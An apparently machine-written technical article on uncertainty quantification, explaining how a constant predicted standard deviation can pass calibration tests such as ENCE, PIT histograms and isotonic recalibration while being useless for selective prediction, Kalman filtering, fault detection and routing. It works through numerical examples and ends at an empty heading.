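# Why good calibration can hide useless uncertainty: constant estimates, sharpness and measures of spread

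## What do calibration, sharpness and constant uncertainty mean?

Calibration is the agreement, on average over many cases, between the uncertainty a forecaster states and what then happens. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events with a stated probability of 30% occur. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning of the year is perfectly calibrated. But her forecasts contain no information beyond the town's climate records, so nobody could use them to choose a day for a picnic.

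Suppose a colleague forecasts a 60% chance of rain on a third of the days and 15% on the rest, and it rains at exactly those rates. His forecasts also average 30%, and a calibration test gives him the same perfect score as the forecaster who always says 30%, but his forecasts are much more useful. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, called the forecaster who repeats the average "clearly useless". Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, still uses such a forecaster to explain why calibration should not be the only criterion.

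The same problem occurs in machine learning. Many models attach an error bar or a confidence to each prediction so that users can decide which predictions to rely on. An error bar that is the same for every input can be the right size on average, but it gives users no way to make that decision.

### Predictive distributions and constant spread

Suppose a courier firm has a model that predicts how many minutes each delivery will take. A plain regression model returns one number, say 30. A probabilistic model returns a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible outcomes. Statisticians write it as a cumulative distribution function $F$, where $F(y)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is $y$ or less. In practice the distribution is often a Gaussian bell curve, which the predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ describe completely.

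A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. With $\mu = 30$ and $\sigma = 5$, the central 90% interval is $\mu \pm 1.645\sigma$, or roughly 22 to 38 minutes. Coverage is the share of outcomes that land inside their intervals. If the interval for case $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and the outcome is $y_i$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } l_i \le y_i \le u_i}{\text{number of all cases}}$$

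The target coverage for 90% intervals is 0.90. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) points out that higher coverage is not better, because anyone can raise it by widening the intervals. Coverage below the target means overconfidence, and coverage far above it means underconfidence.

Uncertainty is homoscedastic if $\sigma$ is the same for every input, and heteroscedastic if it varies. Suppose half the courier's parcels go to town addresses, where the typical error is 1 minute, and half go to the country, where it is 7 minutes. A heteroscedastic model could report $\sigma = 1$ for town and $\sigma = 7$ for country. A homoscedastic model must use one value for both, and the natural choice is the root mean square, $\sqrt{(1^2 + 7^2)/2} = 5$.

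The same two words also describe data. If delivery errors were equally large everywhere, a constant $\sigma$ would be correct and any variation in it would be spurious. A constant $\sigma$ becomes a problem when the size of the errors varies.

A constant $\sigma$ is also a milder fault than the rain forecaster's, because the courier's model can still predict a different $\mu$ for every address and may be very accurate. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) show in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* that any model that makes point predictions can easily be given calibrated intervals of constant width, by measuring how far past outcomes fell from its predictions and using those distances to set the intervals for all new cases. For yes/no events the two faults merge, because the probability $p$ alone determines the variance, $p(1-p)$.

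### Three tests of calibration

Kuleshov and colleagues test quantiles. For every probability level $p$, a share $p$ of the outcomes should fall at or below the predicted $p$-quantile:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{y_t \le F_t^{-1}(p)\} \to p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

as the number of cases $T$ grows, where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 if not. When forecasts pass this test, the range between the 5% and the 95% quantile contains 90% of outcomes, and likewise for every other interval, so the condition also goes by the name of interval calibration.

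An older way to run the same check uses the probability integral transform, or PIT. The PIT value of a case is $F_t(y_t)$, the position of the outcome within its own forecast. A parcel with $\mu = 30$ and $\sigma = 5$ that takes 35 minutes has a PIT value of 0.84, because the model gave 84% probability to 35 minutes or less. Under calibration, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a histogram of them is U-shaped, the distributions are often too narrow; a hump often means they are too wide, and a triangle often means they are biased (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*). Current benchmarks reduce the histogram to a number. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), which compares models that predict from tables of data, reports the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and that of an even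 spread.

Because the quantile test pools all cases, a forecaster can pass it exactly even when its uncertainty is pure noise. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) built such a forecaster in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. The outcomes follow a standard Gaussian, and each forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a heavy-tailed bell curve) centred on zero, with a random width unrelated to the outcome. The ratio of two independent Gaussian variables follows a Cauchy distribution, so the PIT values are exactly uniform.

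Their replacement is variance calibration. At each level of stated uncertainty, the mean squared error should equal the stated variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - \mu(x))^2 \,\big|\, \sigma(x) = \sigma\big] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

Among all parcels with a stated $\sigma$ of 7 minutes, then, the squared errors should average 49. Real data rarely contain the same $\sigma$ twice, so Levi and colleagues sort the cases by $\sigma$ and cut them into $N$ bins of equal size. In each bin $j$ they compute the root mean variance (RMV), which summarises the predicted error, and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the actual one. The expected normalized calibration error averages the relative gaps:

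$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\text{RMV}(j) - \text{RMSE}(j)|}{\text{RMV}(j)}$$

If the courier's model reported 2 minutes in town and 7 in the country, the town bin would contribute $|2-1|/2 = 0.5$ and the country bin 0, so the ENCE would be 0.25.

Wibbeke and colleagues tested a broad set of regression metrics on 26 datasets and found that the metrics often gave conflicting results for the same model. They named ENCE as one of the two most dependable. However, ENCE does not detect constant uncertainty. Levi and colleagues themselves warned that using a single $\sigma$ for every prediction brings ENCE to zero if that $\sigma$ matches the overall error.

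ENCE adapts an idea from classification. A classifier picks a label and gives it a confidence between 0 and 1. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one groups the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the number of cases $n_b$ in bin $b$ out of $n$ in total:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

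In a set of 100 answers, 60 have a confidence of 90%, and 48 of those (80%) are correct. The other 40 have a confidence of 60%, and 24 of those (60%) are correct. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

### Sharpness, dispersion and resolution

None of these tests rewards a forecaster for making precise predictions. Gneiting and colleagues therefore pair calibration with sharpness, the concentration of the predictive distributions. They call sharpness "a property of the forecasts only", so one can compute it before any outcome is known. Sharpness alone does not show that a forecast is good, since a model can state $\sigma = 0.1$ for everything. They recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means choosing the calibrated forecaster with the narrowest distributions.

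A simulation in the same paper shows why the second criterion is necessary. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number $\mu_t$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows $\mu_t$ and issues the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu_t$ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%, and both PIT histograms were flat. But the ideal forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster's.

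Machine learning researchers usually measure sharpness by the mean predicted variance, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed, or the mean predicted standard deviation, which *ScoringBench* reports. Smaller values mean sharper forecasts.

Dispersion is how much the predicted uncertainty differs from input to input. It is usually measured by the coefficient of variation of the $\sigma$ values, which is zero when $\sigma$ is constant. Sharp forecasts need not be dispersed. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster's variance is 1 in every round, so its dispersion is zero, as it should be, because the noise never changes. The climatological forecaster's shortcoming is that its mean doesn't change from round to round.

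The courier provides the reverse case. A model with $\sigma = 5$ for every parcel has a mean predicted variance of 25. A model with $\sigma = 1$ in town and $\sigma = 7$ in the country has a mean predicted variance of $(1 + 49)/2$, which is also 25. By that measure the two are equally sharp, although only one of them separates safe predictions from risky ones. This is no accident of the numbers. Variance calibration forces the mean predicted variance to equal the mean squared error, however the model distributes it over the inputs. (The mean standard deviation does differ, 5 against 4.)

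A theorem of Gneiting and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. If a forecaster always issues the same distribution and still satisfies quantile calibration, that distribution's variance must be at least the average of the true variances, with equality exactly when all the true distributions have the same mean. Sharpness measured as variance therefore penalises a fixed forecast for ignoring changes in the mean but not for ignoring changes in the spread. Gneiting and colleagues knew that an average hides variation in the spread, and for real data they recommended box plots of the interval widths.

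Resolution is the extent to which observed frequencies differ between cases with different forecasts. Unlike sharpness and dispersion, it is calculated from the outcomes. The forecaster who always says 30% has no resolution. Her colleague's two groups of days have rain frequencies of 60% and 15%, so his resolution, measured as the variance of those frequencies across all days, is 0.045. His mean forecast variance is 0.165, which is also 0.045 lower than her 0.21. For calibrated forecasts of yes/no events, resolution always equals this reduction in mean forecast variance, which probably explains why so many people treat sharpness and resolution as synonyms. The two can differ when forecasts are not calibrated. For example, someone who forecasts 0% or 100% for the toss of a coin is as sharp as possible but has no resolution.

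Discrimination is a closely related property, but it is measured by grouping cases by outcome and checking whether the forecasts differed between the groups. For classifiers and language models, it usually means how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

### Where the words come from

The vocabulary comes from weather verification, the checking of forecasts against observations. Sanders (1963) split the forecaster's job into sorting days into categories of likelihood and labelling each category with a probability. He identified the sorting with "sharpness" and the labelling with "validity", and showed that the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, is the sum of a measure of each. According to Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, Sanders also called the sorting term "resolution", a name the meteorologist Allan Murphy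 gave in 1973 to a different term, which is large for good forecasts where Sanders's is small.

DeGroot and Fienberg introduced a third term, refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding suitable randomness to the first one's forecasts reproduces the second one's. The least refined calibrated forecaster is one who gives the average every day.

The 2007 paper by Gneiting and colleagues extended the discussion from rain probabilities to full distributions for continuous quantities such as wind speed, and defined sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, later argued that resolution is a more general counterpart to calibration than sharpness is. Machine learning researchers, including Kuleshov and colleagues and then Levi and colleagues, took up the subject in earnest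 around 2018 and 2019 and also adopted the loose usage.

*Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* (2019) ties sharpness to uncertainty that depends on the input, which is closer to dispersion. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) defines sharpness as $\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)])$, the variance of the outcome frequencies across forecasts, which is Murphy's resolution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) equates sharpness with refinement. Because these definitions differ, the formula is a safer guide than the name. If the formula contains outcomes, it measures resolution or something near it. If it measures how far the $\sigma$ values are from their average, it measures dispersion.

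A single paper can even use "low sharpness" in opposite senses. *ScoringBench* gives sharpness and dispersion separate formulas in its appendix. But in one paragraph there, "low sharpness" means small predicted standard deviations, which are considered good, and about a page later it means an uninformative forecast.

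## How can an uncertainty that never changes pass a calibration test?

A calibration test compares averages, so opposite mistakes in a model's error bars can cancel. A constant uncertainty makes the error bars too wide on easy cases and too narrow on hard ones, but if its overall size is right, these mistakes cancel in the average over all cases and the model passes.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes the same effect in classifiers. A model can be overconfident on one type of input and underconfident on another, yet still look well calibrated on a plot of accuracy against confidence if both types receive similar confidence values. In regression, we can calculate the effect exactly.

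### Two estimators with the same average

Suppose a model always predicts the mean correctly, so all the error comes from noise in the outcomes. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for the easy half of the inputs and 3 for the hard half. Estimator A reports a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ for every input. Estimator B reports the correct values, 1 for the easy inputs and 3 for the hard ones.

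The mean squared error is 1 on the easy cases and 9 on the hard ones, so it is 5 overall. A's stated variance is 5 everywhere, and B's averages $(1+9)/2 = 5$. Both estimators therefore pass the simplest variance test, which checks whether mean squared error equals mean stated variance.

A stricter version of the test divides each error by its own $\sigma$ to get a z-score, then checks whether the mean squared z-score is 1. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) recommends this version because the simple comparison ignores which $\sigma$ belongs to which error. If an estimator swaps B's values, giving 3 for easy inputs and 1 for hard ones, its mean stated variance is still 5, so it passes the simple test. But its mean squared z-score is $(1/9 + 9)/2 \approx 4.6$, so it fails the stricter one.

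A still passes the stricter version, because a constant $\sigma$ can't be paired with the wrong case. Its mean squared z-score is $1/5 = 0.2$ on the easy cases and $9/5 = 1.8$ on the hard ones, which average to exactly 1.

*Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) applied both versions to a simulated set of 5,000 cases with one constant uncertainty, and each gave 1.00. The paper's summary of its simulated datasets lists this uncertainty as unreliable across inputs, but its later plots show no such fault. They also show Gaussian intervals with the right coverage at every level, which should not happen if the noise varies, so the plotted errors probably had constant noise.

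### Coverage, level by level

Prediction intervals are a slightly harder test for A. Its Gaussian 90% interval is the predicted mean plus or minus $1.645 \times 2.24 = 3.68$. This half-width is 3.68 noise standard deviations on an easy case, but only 1.23 on a hard one.

| Stated level | A's interval | Easy cases covered | Hard cases covered | All cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.51 | 87% | 38% | 63% |
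| 80% | ±2.87 | over 99% | 66% | 83% |
| 90% | ±3.68 | over 99% | 78% | 89% |
| 95% | ±4.38 | over 99% | 86% | 93% |
| 99% | ±5.76 | over 99% | 95% | 97% |

B's intervals cover the stated share of cases in both groups at every level. At the 90% level, A's intervals fall short by about one percentage point. That shortfall is indistinguishable from chance on a test set of 1,000 cases, and it reaches two standard errors only at around 3,500 cases.

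A does much worse at the 50% level, and about 60 cases are enough to notice. Pooling errors from a narrow bell curve and a wide one produces a distribution with a taller peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same variance. A's inner intervals therefore contain too many outcomes and its outermost ones too few. The switch from too many to too few comes at about 87%, so A happens to look best around the popular 90% level.

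A similar pattern appeared in real forecasts when Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington. They used 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. One method, a standard autoregressive model (which predicts from recent values of the same series), produced Gaussian distributions whose variance changed only slowly, as a 40-day training window moved forward. Its 90% intervals covered 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%, and its PIT histogram had a hump in the middle.

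A rival method distinguished between weather regimes and let the spread respond to current conditions. Its 50% intervals contained 51.2% of outcomes, and its 90% intervals contained 88.4%. Anyone who checked only the 90% intervals would have preferred the autoregressive model, although the rival's intervals were about a fifth narrower. Varying noise probably doesn't fully explain the hump, because the Gaussian shape also fitted badly at low wind speeds, where the autoregressive forecasts gave some probability to a dead calm that almost never occurred.

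### Recalibration changes the shape and leaves the width constant

A is miscalibrated at the 50% level because it assumes Gaussian errors, which can be corrected without making the uncertainty depend on the input. If we replace the Gaussian around each predicted mean with the pooled error distribution, an equal mixture of Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 3, the 50% interval becomes ±1.08 and the 90% interval ±3.85 for every input. Overall coverage is now exactly right at every level, but the 50% interval covers 72% of the easy cases and 28% of the hard ones, and the 90% interval covers nearly all of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones.

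Nobody has to derive this distribution by hand, because the recalibration procedure of Kuleshov and colleagues produces it from data. On a set of held-out cases, one first computes the PIT value of each outcome, $F_t(y_t)$. For every level $p$ one then counts the share of these values at or below $p$:

$$\hat{P}(p) = \frac{\text{number of cases with } F_t(y_t) \le p}{T}$$

Finally, one fits a curve $R$ through the pairs $(p, \hat{P}(p))$ and replaces every forecast $F$ with $R(F)$. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.

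For example, A's 75% quantile is 1.51 above the predicted mean, but 81% of outcomes fall below it. So $R(0.75) = 0.81$, and the procedure relabels that point as the 81% quantile. Applying the same correction at all levels replaces the Gaussian with the pooled error distribution.

The curve $R$ depends only on $p$, not on the input $x$, so recalibration changes all of A's forecasts in the same way and their intervals stay equally wide. If the original forecasts are Gaussian, the width of every recalibrated interval is proportional to the original $\sigma$, so recalibration neither adds nor removes variation in the uncertainty. When Levi and colleagues recalibrated a network that locates objects in photographs of road scenes, the coefficient of variation of its $\sigma$ values for horizontal position was 0.40 both before and after.

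The procedure works as designed. When Kuleshov and colleagues used it on a Bayesian neural network and eight datasets, the calibration error, a sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies, fell on all eight (on one of them from 0.205 to 0.017). But this drop is no evidence that the uncertainty has become more informative. Levi and colleagues pointed out that $\hat{P}$ never decreases as $p$ rises, so isotonic regression always finds a perfect fit and the recalibrated forecasts are always calibrated up to sampling error, even if the original $\sigma$ values were random. Oddly, they criticized the random case but thought this might be acceptable where every forecast has the same variance.

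Kuleshov and colleagues noted that intervals of uniform width are less useful for finding the inputs on which a model is uncertain. They suggested first training the model to predict $\sigma(x)$ and then recalibrating the error divided by $\sigma(x)$.

### Sorting cases that all have the same uncertainty

Variance calibration, the alternative from Levi and colleagues, compares squared errors with the stated variance separately at each level of $\sigma$, which should prevent cancellation. But A has $\sigma = \sqrt{5}$ for every case, so the test only requires an overall mean squared error of 5, which A meets.

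Pernot distinguishes consistency, which is calibration at each level of predicted uncertainty, from adaptivity, which is calibration for each kind of input. Pernot notes that when the uncertainty is constant, average calibration implies consistency but not adaptivity.

The bins of the ENCE don't help either. A's $\sigma$ values are all equal, so sorting by them leaves the cases in the order of the data file. With 5,000 cases in random order and 10 bins, each bin holds roughly 250 easy and 250 hard cases, so its actual error is close to its stated error of 2.24.

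The ENCE of such an estimator is close to zero but not equal to it. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, worked out the constant case, in which the formula reduces to

$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|\text{RMSE}(j) - \sigma\big|$$

The ENCE uses the absolute value of each bin's deviation, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. These deviations are larger when bins contain fewer points, so the ENCE of a well-calibrated dataset grows with the square root of the number of bins. For 5,000 Gaussian errors and a correct constant $\sigma$, the ENCE is about 5% with 36 bins.

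A's pooled errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its ENCE would be a little higher than that of the correct estimator B, at about 7% rather than 5% with 36 bins and 3.5% rather than 2.5% with 10. With 10 bins the difference is no larger than its chance variation, and both values shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. A would also pass a test suggested by Pernot, which involves computing the ENCE for several numbers of bins $N$, fitting a straight line to the results against $\sqrt{N}$, and checking whether the intercept is zero.

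All this assumes that the tied cases come in random order. Suppose the file happens to list the easy cases first, and the sorting routine leaves ties as it finds them. Five bins then have an actual error of 1 and the other five an error of 3, which gives

$$\text{ENCE} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|2.24 - 1|}{2.24} + \frac{|2.24 - 3|}{2.24}\right) \approx 0.45$$

The same estimator therefore scores 0.035 or 0.45 on the same data, depending on the order of the rows. The second score is more informative, but only because the file order happens to make the test measure adaptivity instead of consistency.

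Ties are common in practice because recalibrating uncertainties with isotonic regression gives many predictions the same value. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, examined 13,885 predicted energies from QM9, a standard dataset of small molecules. After recalibration there were only 138 distinct uncertainty values, and about 1,500 molecules shared the most frequent one. As a worst case, Pernot sorted the tied molecules by the size of their errors. The ENCE rose from 0.063 to 0.33 with 50 bins, and from 0.05 to 0.13 with 15. Random reshuffling hardly changed the ENCE (0.064 ± 0.004), but it could change the result of the straight-line test, which the data failed in their original order and passed in about 8% of 250 random orders.

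The worst case is not a fair test of an uncertainty estimate, though, because sorting by actual error uses the outcomes. Even a constant $\sigma$ that was exactly right would fail. With Gaussian noise and many small bins, its ENCE would be about 0.54. Sorting based on the inputs, such as from easy to hard, avoids this problem.

### A constant forecast and a constant spread

A's forecasts have a constant spread, but their centre moves with the input. In the 2007 simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the climatological forecaster keeps both the centre and the spread fixed, while the ideal forecaster's distribution follows the changing mean $\mu_t$.

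Two more forecasters took part. The "unfocused" forecaster averages the ideal distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. "Hamill's forecaster", named after the author of an earlier example, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. The first student's forecasts are half a unit too high, the second's are half a unit too low, and the third's have the right centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

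| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width, 50% | Mean width, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 |

All four PIT histograms were practically flat. At the 50% level, the unfocused forecaster would rank first on coverage alone. Hamill's forecaster is not strictly calibrated, but its PIT values differ from a uniform distribution by at most 0.0032 in cumulative probability, which is too little to see in a histogram.

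The climatological forecaster passes the calibration test through the same cancellation as A, except that the easy and hard cases are now different values of $\mu_t$. Its 90% interval is always −2.33 to 2.33, which contains 98% of outcomes in rounds with $\mu_t = 0$ but only 63% in rounds with $\mu_t = 2$.

A constant spread is right for the ideal forecaster because the noise in that simulation never changes, but it is wrong for A, where the noise depends on the input. If the inputs gave no way to tell easy cases from hard ones, each case would be equally likely to have either noise level, and the recalibrated version of A would be the best possible forecast.

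### What forecasts and outcomes can show on their own

Gneiting and colleagues did define one kind of calibration that the climatological forecaster lacks. They called it exceedance calibration, and it requires that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t^{-1}\big(F_t(x)\big) \to x \quad \text{for all } x$$

where $G_t$ is the true distribution of outcome $t$. For the climatological forecaster the average tends to $x/\sqrt{2}$ instead. A fails too: if its predicted means average zero and are unrelated to difficulty, the limit is $0.89x$. But the formula contains $G_t$, which nobody observes outside a simulation, and Gneiting and colleagues knew of no obvious way to estimate the condition from data.

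The calibration conditions that one can check require only forecasts and outcomes. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) identifies auto-calibration as the strongest of these. It requires that, among all cases given the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Although this is demanding, the climatological forecaster satisfies it. The recalibrated version of A does too, provided that the predicted mean is unrelated to difficulty, because any group of cases with the same forecast is then half easy and half hard. To detect the problem in such an estimator, a tester needs more information about the cases, because no calibration test that treats them as an unordered collection of forecasts and outcomes can reveal it, however many cases there are.

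Grouping cases by predicted mean can sometimes expose a constant uncertainty. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) objects that quantile calibration averages over the whole dataset, and proposes that squared errors should match the stated variance within groups that share the same predicted mean and variance. If the hard cases also tend to have larger predicted values, as long deliveries might, A fails this test. Binning the data by two variables at once leaves fewer cases in each bin, however.

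The order of the cases in time can also help show that an uncertainty fails to change when it should. In the wind forecasts, the squared distances of the autoregressive model's PIT values from their midpoint were positively correlated at lags of up to five hours. Large errors came in runs, which suggested that the noise changed over time in ways the model's nearly constant variance did not reflect.

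Most often, though, the missing information is in the inputs. The mean squared z-score of the QM9 energy predictions was 0.96, close to the target of 1, and the z-scores averaged almost exactly zero. Pernot then plotted the z-scores against molecular mass. The stated uncertainties were probably too large for molecules lighter than the main cluster at 125 to 130 daltons, and slightly too small for heavier ones. They were also too large for molecules with few atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. Over- and underestimates can therefore cancel even when, as here, the uncertainties vary from one input to the next.

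## What does a user lose when the uncertainty is constant?

Even when errors in an uncertainty estimate cancel out over a dataset, they matter to anyone who has to treat individual cases differently. In the running example, estimator A gives every input a standard deviation of 2.24, while estimator B gives easy inputs 1 and hard inputs 3. Both predict the same means, so any difference in their results comes only from the uncertainty.

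### Leaving out the uncertain cases

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases with low predicted uncertainty and abstains on the rest. Suppose a user wants to keep the safest half of the predictions. Sorting by B's uncertainty keeps exactly the easy cases, so the root mean square error falls from 2.24 to 1. A's values are all tied, so the user can only pick a half at random, and the error stays at 2.24. (Plotting the remaining error as more cases are removed gives a sparsification curve, a common test of uncertainty estimates.)

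A fixed threshold works no better. If the user only accepts predictions with a standard deviation below 2, they reject all of A's predictions, and if the limit is 2.5, they accept them all.

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, worked out the best possible rule. They charge a price $\lambda$ for each abstention and add it to the squared error on the answered cases:

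$$\text{risk} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{answer}\}\big] + \lambda \cdot P(\text{abstain})$$

The model minimizes risk by predicting the conditional mean when the variance of the outcome given the input, $\sigma^2(x)$, is at most $\lambda$, and abstaining otherwise. Applying this rule to the stated variances of A and B gives the following average losses per case.

| Price of abstaining | Cost with A | Cost with B |
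|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (abstains on all) | 0.5 (abstains on all) |
| 3 | 3 (abstains on all) | 2 (answers easy cases) |
| 5 | 5 (answers all) | 3 (answers easy cases) |
| 7 | 5 (answers all) | 4 (answers easy cases) |
| 10 | 5 (answers all) | 5 (answers all) |

B's advantage is largest at a price of 5, and it disappears below 1 and above 9, where the right policy is the same for every case.

Because a suitable $\lambda$ is hard to choose, Denis and colleagues prefer to fix the share of cases to reject. Their proof must then also assume that the variance isn't constant over any sizeable group of inputs. Otherwise there may be no threshold that rejects the required share. They break ties in an estimated variance by smoothing it, but if the estimate is constant, this amounts to rejecting cases at random.

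*Distributional regression with reject option* (Dombry and Zaoui, 2025) extended the rule to full predictive distributions. The model abstains where the expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is too high. The CRPS measures how far a distribution is from the outcome. For a Gaussian, its expected value is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so it is constant whenever $\sigma$ is. It is also constant for the recalibrated version of A, whose distributions all have the same shape.

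Classifiers have a similar limitation. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far a classifier falls short of one that accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong ones. Recalibrating with a monotone curve can't close this gap because it doesn't change the order of the confidences.

### Combining measurements

Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with independent errors whose standard deviations are 1 and 3. A user who has only a constant uncertainty must treat the readings as equally good and average them. The error variance of the average is $(1 + 9)/4 = 2.5$, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using the better reading alone.

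The best weights are proportional to the inverse of each variance, which here means 0.9 and 0.1. The resulting variance is

$$\frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 1/9} = 0.9$$

A's own figures would not reveal the problem. With a stated variance of 5 for each reading, the formula gives a variance of 2.5 for the combination. The true variance is 0.5 if both readings are easy and 4.5 if both are hard, but it averages 2.5 over random pairs, so the combined estimate is still calibrated on average. With B's weights the average falls to 1.7, and the whole improvement comes from pairs with one easy and one hard reading.

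Levi and colleagues cited the Kalman filter as one reason to want an uncertainty for each prediction. This algorithm tracks a moving object by combining each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones. If the prediction has error variance $P$ and the measurement has variance $R$, the filter moves its estimate a fraction $K = P/(P+R)$ of the way towards the measurement. With $P = 3$, B's variances give $K = 0.75$ for easy measurements and 0.25 for hard ones, while A's give 0.375 for both. After one step, the average error variance is 1.5 with B and 1.875 with A.

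*Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) reports an experiment very close to this comparison. A Kalman filter tracked a car from its laser scans, using either a separate covariance (the multidimensional version of a variance) for each scan or the average of those covariances for every scan. On held-out parts of ten sequences from the KITTI driving dataset, the varying covariance generally matched or beat the constant one, even though the researchers had tuned the filter's other settings for the constant one.

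Uncertainty that varies must also be about the right size. *VeloBins* (2026) estimates a drone's velocity from motion sensors. One of its network variants predicted velocity accurately but did poorly after a Kalman filter processed its output, because the predicted variance was too large and the filter discarded the network's updates.

Constant uncertainty also affects fault detection. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that locates the corners of a runway in camera images and rejects results that don't fit the runway's known shape, given the stated uncertainties. A simpler check would set off an alarm when an error exceeds three stated standard deviations. With A, that limit is always 6.7. A fault on an easy case therefore has to exceed 6.7 times the normal noise to set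 off the alarm, while ordinary noise on hard cases sets it off 2.5% of the time instead of 0.3%.

### Deciding where to spend effort

Routing sends difficult cases to a person or a stronger model. Suppose an expert who makes no errors can take over half the cases. If we choose the half with the highest uncertainty under B, the expert gets all the hard cases and the mean squared error over the whole set falls from 5 to 0.5. A's uncertainty is the same for every case, so the choice is random and the error falls only to 2.5.

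*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with language models. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 4,828 mathematics questions and stated its confidence in each answer. Questions with a confidence below a threshold went to a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash. The researchers used half of the questions to choose a threshold that would limit the loss of accuracy compared with sending every question to the stronger model.

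Training the small model with several reinforcement learning methods that reward good calibration still left its confidences clustered at a few high values. Adding a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning spread them out. With one method, DCPO, and a permitted loss of two percentage points, the added stage cut the share of questions sent on from 82.9% to 33.3%. Accuracy hardly changed (82.6% without it and 82.8% with it).

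Without the fine-tuning, the share was 82.9% whether the permitted loss was one point or two. This is probably because so many answers had the same confidence that the next threshold down would have let through too many errors. With the fine-tuning, raising the permitted loss from one point to two cut the share from 77.4% to 33.3%. Other methods gained less. For one called RLCR, the share fell from 45.9% to 39.2% at the two-point limit.

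These confidences were clustered rather than constant, and the fine-tuning changed their calibration as well as their spread. But better calibration is unlikely to explain much of the gain. The researchers fitted the threshold to observed errors, so the order of the confidences and the number of answers that share a value matter far more than whether all the confidences are too high or too low.

Wang and colleagues also tested letting the model abstain, with an error rate of at most 10% on the questions it answered. For two of the five training methods, no threshold was certain enough to meet this limit, so the model had to abstain on every question. After the fine-tuning, it could answer about half.

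Active learning applies the same idea to training data, by choosing which cases to label. Suppose the model didn't know the mean outcome in the easy and hard groups and had to estimate both from 100 labels. A constant uncertainty gives no reason to prefer either group, and an even split has an average error variance of $(1/50 + 9/50)/2 = 0.10$. The best split is proportional to the standard deviations, with 25 labels for the easy group and 75 for the hard one, and reduces the average to 0.08. The gain is modest, and labelling only the most uncertain cases would lose it, because the easy group would get no labels.

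### The refinement ordering

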